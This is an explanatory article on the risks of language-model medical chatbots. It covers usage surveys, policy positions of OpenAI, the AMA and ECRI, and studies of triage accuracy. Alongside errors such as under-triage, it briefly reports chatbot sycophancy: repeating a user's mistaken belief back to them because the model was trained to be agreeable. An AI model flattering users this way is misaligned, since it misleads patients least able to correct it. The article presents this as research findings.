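# Language models that talk to patients: the risks of medical chatbots and multi-agent systems in healthcare

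## Where language models now stand between patients and clinicians

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers a person's health questions in ordinary language. Such programs have existed for decades, but the current ones run on large language models and have far more users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Clinics use similar models to take patients' histories and draft replies to their messages, and in Utah a model renews prescriptions. Most of these models are general-purpose, and people ask about chest pain in the same chat window they use to look for recipes.

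### Models, chatbots and agents

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to whatever text it receives. It builds the reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then uses those probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

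A chatbot is a language model that the user writes to in a chat window. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the conversation so far, along with the company's instructions, which the user normally does not see. An agent is a model given a role and a task, and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or access to a patient's record. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages and combine their work into one answer or action. One agent might question the patient while another checks the proposed doses, and both may be copies of the same model with different instructions.

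The same question can bring different answers, partly because of the draw. If the score of token *i* is zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose only two tokens are in play, one that leads towards "call an ambulance" and one that leads towards "try an antacid", and the first scores two points higher. At T = 1 the software draws the antacid about 12 times in 100. At T = 0.5 it does so about twice in 100. Real replies involve hundreds of such draws, and later ones can correct an early one, but the arithmetic explains why a single trial of a chatbot on a single case proves little.

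The text that reaches the model also varies with the user's wording, earlier messages, stored memories and connected medical records. The model varies too. In July 2026, people on ChatGPT's free plan had GPT-5.5 Instant for health questions, while paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as its strongest model yet for health. A finding about "ChatGPT" therefore applies to one model on one date, under one set of instructions.

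### Five arrangements

Consumer health chatbots are open to the public outside any clinic, and only the patient reads their answers. The best-documented example is ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced it on 7 January for a small group of users from a waiting list, outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It was a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect Apple Health, other wellness apps and, in the United States, their medical records, and information from it did not flow back into other chats. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but suggested using it to understand recent test results, among other things.

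On 23 July OpenAI opened the service to all US users aged 18 and over, including those with free accounts, on the web and on Apple's mobile devices. Because more than 70% of the early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. ChatGPT asks permission first by default, but users can turn off this request. On 17 November, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) still gave no release date for the Android version. A week later, Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026) reported its release. Faisal's *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (2026) noted that the same expansion included Dots, an OpenAI assistant that can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. With Dots, a conversation about someone's health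 can start without that person asking a question. OpenAI has given no date for other countries.

In the second arrangement, a model interviews the patient before a visit and passes a summary to the clinician. Google's research system AMIE, which questions patients by text, can do this. The clinician sees the summary only after the patient has completed the interview alone with the software.

Other tools draft clinicians' replies to patients. Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, offers one. When a patient writes through the hospital's portal, the model drafts an answer, and a doctor or nurse edits it, discards it or sends it. This is clinician review in the strict sense, because a clinician must see the draft, and may change it, before it reaches the patient.

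A fourth group of products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare, advises the clinician and never addresses the patient. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, announced "computer-use agents", which operate other healthcare software, so the product can now carry out tasks as well as answer doctors' questions. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* cited an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI to keep up with research or to help with records, about double the share in 2023. That figure covers AI of every kind, including tools that help with records rather than diagnosis.

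The last arrangement is a system that acts by itself, such as the one with which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah.

### One case of chest pain

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and has high blood pressure. On a Sunday evening she carries her shopping up three flights of stairs, starts to sweat, and feels a tightness across her chest that spreads to her jaw. The tightness fades when she sits down but returns an hour later, while she is resting after dinner. A clot is narrowing one of the arteries that supply her heart, and she needs an ambulance. Instead, she tells a chatbot that her chest feels tight after a spicy meal and asks what works for heartburn.

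The first error is that Ruth leaves out the stairs, the jaw and the sweating. She has already decided what is wrong, so these details do not seem relevant to her question about heartburn. Naheed Ali, a physician interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), gave a similar example. Someone who asks which supplements help with constant tiredness will probably get a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, and may not be prompted to consider thyroid disease, sleep apnoea or depression. A doctor would ask Ruth when the tightness began, and a chatbot can too if its training and instructions lead it to.

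The model then infers a cause, and acid reflux is a reasonable guess given a spicy meal and a tight chest. Ruth's connected records might or might not improve that guess. She stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets in the spring, but her record still lists them, so the model treats her blood pressure as under control. OpenAI warns users about outdated entries like this and asks them to check important details against the original source. The model could also hallucinate, which means making a statement that neither its sources nor the facts support. For example, it could tell Ruth that her last heart tracing was normal when her record contains no heart tracing.

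The wording of the reply can introduce a third error. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. The recommended course of action is called the disposition, which may be self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that reflux is the most likely cause, that an antacid should help, and that she should seek care if the pain gets worse. The disposition is self-care, which is less urgent care than her case needs, an error called under-triage. The warning is sound general advice, but it doesn't help Ruth because her pain has come back without getting worse. A reply could also mention reflux but open by telling her to call an ambulance. However, a chatbot that sent every case of heartburn to hospital would fill emergency departments and teach its users to ignore it.

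The outcome also depends on what the patient does. Good advice fails if Ruth waits until morning, worries about the bill, or rephrases her question until she gets a milder answer. In this case she takes the antacid, the tightness happens to ease, and she books a routine appointment for Tuesday.

At the fifth point, a language model shapes what the clinician hears. On Monday the clinic's history-taking assistant interviews Ruth, who repeats the chatbot's guess from Sunday as her diagnosis. The assistant's summary, "reflux after spicy food, relieved by antacid", accurately records what she said. The nurse who reviews Monday's summaries sees no reason to bring the appointment forward, and the drafting tool writes a courteous paragraph about diet for her to send. Ruth doesn't mention her jaw until Tuesday, when the doctor asks how she managed the stairs. A heart tracing and a blood test for troponin,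 a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, show a heart attack. An ambulance takes her to hospital, where a cardiologist opens the artery with a stent. She has lost a day and a half, and some of the heart muscle will not recover.

Researchers usually test models on tidier cases than Ruth's. They would turn her evening into a vignette, a short written case of perhaps four lines with an agreed disposition. A benchmark is a set of vignettes or other test items with a fixed scoring rule, which allows researchers to compare models. OpenAI's own benchmark, HealthBench, scores replies against criteria written by physicians, which cover safety, clarity and whether the reply directs the patient to more urgent care when it should. OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. Such scores mainly measure the second and third errors. They miss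 the first if the vignette already mentions the stairs and the jaw, and because they score only the reply, they don't measure whether Ruth calls the ambulance.

### Use and attitudes

KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Twenty-nine per cent had used it for physical health and 16% for mental health. Doctors and other professionals remained the most common source, at 80%, followed by search engines (68%), many of which now show AI-written summaries above their results. Sixteen per cent of all adults had used AI for a form of triage, to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care for a physical problem.

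Regular use is growing. In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI, using its own data, counted 230 million people worldwide asking health questions each week in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. The January count included "wellness" questions, so an unknown share of it concerns workouts and meal plans.

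People who had used AI for health did so mainly for speed, with 65% naming quick information or support as a major reason. Fewer named the cost of seeing a provider (19%) or having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%). Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% cited cost. Without a chatbot, people who lack affordable or available care may get no advice at all.

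KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health. These numbers are a poor measure of risk, because many questions need no doctor and we can't tell from the poll whether a decision to stay at home was sensible or like Ruth's. Users' confidence in their ability to judge the answers is little reassurance. In the May poll, 69% of monthly users believed they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of people who used AI for health rarely or never. Regular users may have learned from practice, or people who trust their own judgement may be more likely to keep asking.

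Forty-one per cent of people who had used AI for health had also uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Yet 77% of the public were concerned about the privacy of such data, as were 65% of those who had uploaded it.

People are less favourable towards AI when doctors use it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Thirty-seven per cent expected AI to improve patients' health, 36% expected it to make health worse, and 26% expected little difference. Views varied considerably by task. While 78% would accept AI as a translator, with or without a human check, 46% wanted it to have no part in decisions on insurance claims.

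Younger and lower-income adults have the strongest reasons to use chatbots, but they are among the more pessimistic about AI in healthcare. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to ask AI about their health, yet the share of them who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among lower-income adults, who more often turn to chatbots because they cannot afford a doctor, 41% expect worse outcomes and 25% expect better ones. Pew asked about AI in diagnosis and treatment, so people can consistently hold this view and still ask a chatbot about their health.

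*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that doctors and other providers tell them when they use AI. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the same survey, added that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and that nearly half were unsure whether one already had. Ruth knew on Sunday that she was writing to a chatbot, but she had no way to know that a model had drafted the nurse's reply on Monday unless the clinic told her.

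## Three views on letting language models talk to patients

Without a chatbot, Ruth would probably have typed her question about heartburn into a search engine and taken the same antacid. Some will therefore conclude that the chatbot did her no harm, and that a slightly better one would have saved her a day and a half. Others will object that nobody with medical training judged her symptoms on Sunday night, or that no company should have offered her the model before learning how people describe a heart attack to it.

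Most of the public argument about medical chatbots develops one of three views. On the access view, companies should offer the tools widely now. On the oversight view, a model may talk to patients but a clinician should decide. On the testing view, general-purpose models should stay out of direct patient care until researchers have tested them there with real users and regulators have approved them for it. The best-known proponents of these views have interests of their own. OpenAI sells the product, the American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors whose work it might replace, and the patient-safety organisation ECRI keeps its full guidance on hazards for its members.

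### Offer the tools now

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, is the fullest statement of the access view. Its first premise is that care is scarce and expensive. About one American in five lives in a rural area, and since 2010 an average of ten rural hospitals a year have closed or given up their inpatient beds. Of those that remain, 46% lose money. In Gallup's surveys, Americans grade their health system C+ for access and D+ for cost. Costs were about to rise for many of them. Enhanced insurance subsidies, which around 24 million people had used, expired one week before Bove (2026) covered OpenAI's argument in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*.

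The next premise is that people already ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI counted more than 40 million people a day doing so on ChatGPT. It also reported that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the previous three months. That looks high, because KFF's poll found 32% over a whole year, and a Rock Health survey of current use in March, cited in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*, found the same share. But the lower figure is enough to support the premise. If ChatGPT stopped answering health questions, many of its users would move to a rival or to a search engine with AI summaries.

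The argument depends mostly on a third premise, that the fair comparison is with a web search or no care at all. OpenAI implies this more than it argues it. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. People in "hospital deserts", more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, send over 580,000 health messages a week.

Neither number is strong evidence. People are at work for most of those nine hours, and they may well ask about other subjects in the evening too. In OpenAI's own table, about 4% of health messages in Wyoming come from hospital deserts, the highest share of any state, and in most states the share is below 1%. (The state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, less than the total OpenAI gives for a single week, so one of the two is probably mislabeled.) Most people who ask ChatGPT about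 their health therefore live near a hospital. If they can't get care, the obstacle is more likely to be money, a waiting list or the time of day than distance.

OpenAI's individual stories are more persuasive. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, whose sudden loss of vision the family had put down to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke and of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure). Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital, and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. A company picks its successes for a report like this, and would not have included Ruth. Still, the story fairly illustrates supporters' hope that when a family has settled on the wrong explanation and no doctor is involved, the model will push them to see one.

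Much of the use OpenAI describes is also less contentious than this. Users send between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to gather studies for an appeal after his insurer refused to pay for a treatment, and he won.

OpenAI concludes from these premises that regulators should make it easier to offer such tools. It wants a clear route to market for AI medical devices that consumers use by themselves. It also argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should not ask for evidence on every disease such a device might encounter, because that would be "neither feasible nor necessary".

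Some physicians go further. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, described an August opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and co-authors. They argue that generative AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, selecting tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI that is better than doctors to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030. If they are right, even patients who have a doctor might be better off with the software. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription renewals, has similar ambitions. A 2025 headline about its fundraising included the phrase "AI doctor to the masses".

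Opponents generally accept that care is scarce and that people already use chatbots. But they object to comparing chatbots with no care at all, because some of those people would otherwise have rung a nurse or booked an appointment. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites rising costs and hospital closures, as OpenAI does, but warns that they will lead more patients to use a chatbot in place of professional advice.

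To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70 in 100 people with a worrying symptom choose the right course of action after a web search, 80 after asking a chatbot and 95 after speaking to a nurse. Every 100 people who switch from a web search to the chatbot would then make ten more right decisions, while every 100 who switch from a nurse would make 15 fewer. The chatbot would improve decisions overall only if less than 40% of its users would otherwise have spoken to a nurse, a share that KFF's poll did not measure. The gain over a web search may also not exist. According to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants in a large trial who used a language model made no better decisions than those who relied on online searches or their own judgement. If that also holds for current models, switching from a web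 search brings no gain to offset the loss from switching from a nurse.

OpenAI concedes that AI alone will not reopen a closed hospital or restore a maternity unit, and it describes ChatGPT Health as "designed to support, not replace, medical care". This is hard to reconcile with the third premise. If someone has no medical care, there is nothing for the chatbot to support, and Santoso was asking about a possible stroke.

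### Let a clinician decide

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to software that takes the doctor's place in a decision, but not to patients talking to chatbots. It has published suggested prompts for patients, announced in *New AMA infographic helps patients safely navigate AI in healthcare*, and advises them to use AI as a complement to what their doctors tell them.

In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry (2026) explains the reasoning behind the policies that AMA delegates adopted in June. Good care means applying the best evidence to a particular patient, which requires a physician who knows that patient's needs. Models can help find and organise the evidence, but they also hallucinate, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Nobody yet knows their long-term effect on patients' health. A physician should therefore direct their use and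 remain accountable for the result. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that "technology should support better care" and should not come between patients and the care they need.

The AMA's requests depend on the setting. For AI that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously in diagnosing patients, prescribing or managing their care, the delegates told the association to seek laws with five requirements. The tool must work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". It must preserve continuity of care, including when a patient moves between providers. Its makers must have transparent, auditable data showing that it is safe and effective. Regulations, including rules on liability and documentation, must cover the tool, and it must comply with the AMA's existing AI policy.

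The phrase "at the direction of" leaves room for a tool to act without clinician review. A doctor could give a tool a standing instruction, for example to renew a certain blood-pressure drug for stable patients, and never see the individual renewals. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association in March, asked for a much stricter rule, a model law declaring that AI will not serve as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician".

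Consumer chatbots have no treating physician to direct them, so the American Medical Association (AMA) proposes restricting what they may do without a clinician in the conversation. In April it wrote to three congressional caucuses about mental health chatbots, and *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* lists its requests. A chatbot would have to make clear that it is not human, and could not present itself as a licensed clinician. It could not diagnose or treat a mental health condition without appropriate regulatory review. Developers would have to ensure that chatbots detect self-harm risk and immediately refer users to help. They would also have to monitor safety and report adverse events. The AMA also wants limits on data collection, stricter standards for tools that children use, and little or no advertising.

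Many health systems follow the oversight view in practice, using tools that draft replies for a nurse to edit. Their trade body, the American Hospital Association, has concentrated on products already in use. The trade publication 24x7 reported that the association asked the FDA to direct its monitoring at higher-risk AI devices, a category much broader than chatbots.

Emanuel and his co-authors reject the premise that involving a clinician improves the decision. Doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it, and if the software is more accurate, a doctor who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. According to Owens, Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art". That may be true, but it doesn't address the *JAMA* article's claim about which arrangement leaves patients healthier. Whyte also asked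 whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. They probably wouldn't, but Ruth was at home on a Sunday evening with no doctor available.

It is also unclear whether the AMA objects to autonomous software on principle or because there isn't enough evidence for it. The AMA has ruled out a medical licence for AI, as the full headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* states. Yet Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summed up the association's October framework for AI agents as requiring that AI "earn clinical authority through evidence". If trials showed that a model renewed prescriptions more safely than doctors do, the framework as Bruce described it would seem to permit what the March resolution would outlaw.

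The AMA's main concession is about access. In the April letters, it accepted that "well-designed, purpose-built" tools could help patients who would otherwise struggle to get mental healthcare, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). "Purpose-built" excludes ChatGPT, which most people use. But if the AMA accepts that software can help someone with no clinician, it cannot also insist that a clinician take part every time.

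### Test first

ECRI, an independent non-profit that investigates medical devices and safety incidents, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, followed by sudden loss of access to electronic records and then substandard or fake medical products. ECRI argues that general-purpose models were not designed or validated for healthcare and are not regulated as medical devices. The models write like experts even when they are wrong, so the people who most need advice are poorly placed to notice a bad answer.

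ECRI's testers asked one chatbot whether they could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. This pad carries current safely out of the body during an operation. The chatbot approved the position, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. Other chatbots suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. These failures are real, but the electrode example is more relevant to staff who consult a chatbot at work than to patients at home, because it is a question that a member of an operating team would ask.

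The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent its experts judge them to be, which need not match how often or how badly they hurt people. Chatbots' first place is therefore not evidence that they injure more patients than fake medicines do. ECRI also tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and excluded health products such as ChatGPT Health.

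In the Oxford trial, language models that did well on standard tests of medical knowledge did much worse when members of the public used them. The researchers argue that a high test score is therefore a poor reason to put a model in front of patients. They want developers to test models in the real world before deployment, just as drug companies must run trials in people before selling a new medicine, however promising the laboratory results. Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the trial's lead medical practitioner, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

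OpenAI disputes that existing tests are inadequate. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that more than 260 doctors had worked on HealthBench, and that newer models are more likely to ask follow-up questions and to send users to a professional. The analogy with drugs is also open to challenge, because a medicine stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a developer may replace its model before the results appear. Requiring a full trial of every version could keep patients on an older, worse model.

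Supporters of testing can answer that a new version needs a new check but not a repeat of the whole process. The AMA has proposed a similar approach for the tools that health insurers use to review claims, with an audit at least once a year and another after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. An audit of records is much quicker than a trial with patients, but it might miss the failures that the Oxford researchers found.

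ECRI concedes that chatbots can give valuable help, and it does not call them inherently dangerous. It advises patients to learn the tools' limits and check what they are told with a knowledgeable source, and it advises health systems to set up AI governance committees, train their clinicians and audit performance. It does not ask companies to withdraw chatbots or stop them from answering medical questions. ECRI shares the premises of the testing view, but its recommendations are closer to the oversight view. Its advice to patients also has a weakness that OpenAI would point out, which is that a patient who could easily check with a knowledgeable source would have less need of the chatbot.

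### A guide for people who already use chatbots

Some researchers have set aside the question of whether chatbots should be allowed to talk to patients. In February, a team led from the University of Birmingham announced *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide*, a free-standing project to help the public use general-purpose chatbots more safely. Its lead author, Joseph Alderman, called such use "a current reality" and argued that ignoring it leaves people to deal with the hazards alone. Public health researchers call this approach harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer without first requiring people to stop.

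The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* (2026) names four risks. A chatbot may give plausible but wrong guidance, reinforce social biases that already make some people's care worse, or expose private medical information. It may also repeat a user's mistaken belief back to them, because developers have trained it to be agreeable. AI researchers call this tendency "sycophancy", and Ruth's question about heartburn could prompt it. Researchers from more than 20 institutions are taking part in the project, three members of the public are co-investigators, and a public steering group helps set the direction.

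Supporters of all three views could back such a guide, but it would help only if people read advice about chatbots and remember it when they are ill. Ruth might have mentioned the stairs and her jaw if she had read advice to list every symptom before naming a cause. But she would have had to read it before Sunday and think it applied to indigestion.

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026), Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning sees no obvious mandate for the National Health Service (NHS) to train people to use commercial AI products, but thinks it may have to consider doing so because patients will use them anyway. He also notes that attitudes to privacy have changed. By May 2016, up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out of care.data, an NHS plan to link patients' records, and NHS England abandoned it that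 July. Many patients now paste their test results and medication lists into chatbots that are not covered by the safeguards that applied to care.data.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about conversation. Even if a model knows a great deal of medicine, the access view depends on the model conveying that knowledge to a worried person who leaves things out, and doing so better than a web search would. The Oxford researchers found that the models they tested did not, and it is an open question whether newer models do.

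Emergencies should be evaluated separately because an average can hide failures in them. A chatbot that improves a thousand decisions about colds and rashes might still miss a heart attack. How many small benefits could make up for one such miss is a moral question that test results can't answer. A related worry is that if the model tends to agree with patients who are mistaken, frightened or mentally unwell, it does the most harm to those least able to correct it. ECRI's advice to check the answer is of little use to them.

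Developers could respond by having several agents check one another's work. If this catches most errors, the case for oversight is somewhat weaker, because software could provide the second opinion that the AMA wants from a doctor. The quality of the doctor's opinion matters just as much. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), so a nurse who approves 50 drafts in a morning may add little scrutiny.

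Only trials in real care can measure whether patients end up healthier, so all of this evidence is indirect. The three camps also disagree about what to do until those trials are done. Supporters of access would let people use the tools in the meantime and take into account the harm of withholding them. Supporters of testing put the burden of proof on the companies, as the law does with drugs.

Utah's prescription renewals raise the question of whether software should ever act without a clinician. The answer depends partly on error rates, but people who agree that the software makes fewer mistakes than a doctor could still disagree. Some might believe that a person should make the decision, while others might believe that an adult who understands the risk is entitled to choose the software. Some patients will be harmed under any arrangement a state permits, and the law must determine whether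 the developer, the clinic, the supervising doctor or the patient bears the loss.

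## Does medical knowledge survive a conversation with a patient?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Supporters of testing rely on this Oxford trial, whose results *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each read one or two medical cases, written as though the illness were their own and had begun at home. They then chose the healthcare service they needed from five options (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department (A&E), or an ambulance) and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

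Three doctors wrote the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the four doctors' combined list. The cases also included details of the patient's life and medical history that were irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to decide what to mention.

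The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on disposition, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how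 urgent their case was.

A disposition answer counted as wrong if it differed at all from the doctors' choice, so going to A&E when the case called for an ambulance was scored the same as staying at home. Many of the wrong answers were therefore not dangerous. Even a participant who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten, because the models themselves were wrong that often. Participants across all the groups were right 43% of the time, only 13 percentage points below the models' own score on the question that matters most to a sick person.

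### Where the answers were lost

The researchers also searched each conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, which shows how much was lost at each stage.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
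| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points lower than when they had the whole case. The rate for participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower. The larger loss therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer.

Participants had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. A small later study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), also suggests that laypeople have trouble judging the quality of chatbots' answers. Five physicians who rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude saw clear differences in accuracy and in how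 well the answers conveyed urgency. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

To study the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones case mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Some people got narrow answers because they asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

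The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they wrote almost entirely about a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two others they gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In a single conversation with someone in Britain, one chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

Two participants with the brain-bleed case got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reproduced their messages. One described a "terrible headache", a stiff neck, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. The other also reported a stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this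 person to go to an emergency room or call emergency services.

A headache that reaches full force at once is a typical sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor would also give weight to the word "suddenly." But a doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began, and would have worried about meningitis whatever the answer. Chance may also have contributed, since each participant saw only one reply.

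### Chatbots that answered without asking

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, found the same lack of questions in a red-teaming study, which deliberately looks for a system's failures. They collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, on internal medicine, women's health and children's health. They entered each question into the public websites of four chatbots and gathered nearly all the answers between September and December 2024. Physicians then judged all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write.

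Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama, mostly version 3.1 (43.2%). The physicians considered 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama. These rates date from late 2024, and companies have since replaced all of the models. No doctors answered the same questions for comparison, and only one physician judged each answer.

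The most common fault was failing to ask a necessary question about the patient. Several chatbots recommended water for a constipated or congested child without checking whether the child was a young baby, for whom water can be fatal. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check whether the object could be a button battery, which a doctor must remove urgently. One of the 222 questions, "How do I know if it's heartburn?", was close to Ruth's. GPT-4o described sensations that supposedly made a heart problem unlikely, and the reviewing physician noted that a patient could die of a missed heart attack as a result.

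A missing question may also have contributed to a poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. According to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

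BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* noted that the doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide as a food, mentioned it as a chemical substitute for some other purpose, or warned the man against eating it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. A question about how the man planned to use it might have prevented the poisoning, but he had studied nutrition and regarded the diet as an experiment, so he might have continued anyway.

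Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the error. He was more concerned about what their otherwise good answers left out.

### What the tests measured

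The three models in the Oxford trial generally pass medical exams. To test whether exam results predicted how well users would do, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the trial's medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. A model's exam score on a topic barely predicted its users' performance. The models scored higher on the exam questions than their users did in the trial in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right.

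The reason is that exam questions differ from the ones the public asks. Draelos and colleagues reproduce a typical exam question that gives a woman's age, pulse and blood pressure, describes her thyroid and eye movements, and then lists a few possible causes. Someone has already interviewed and examined her and discarded the irrelevant details. The public's questions are more like "How do you fix numbness?"

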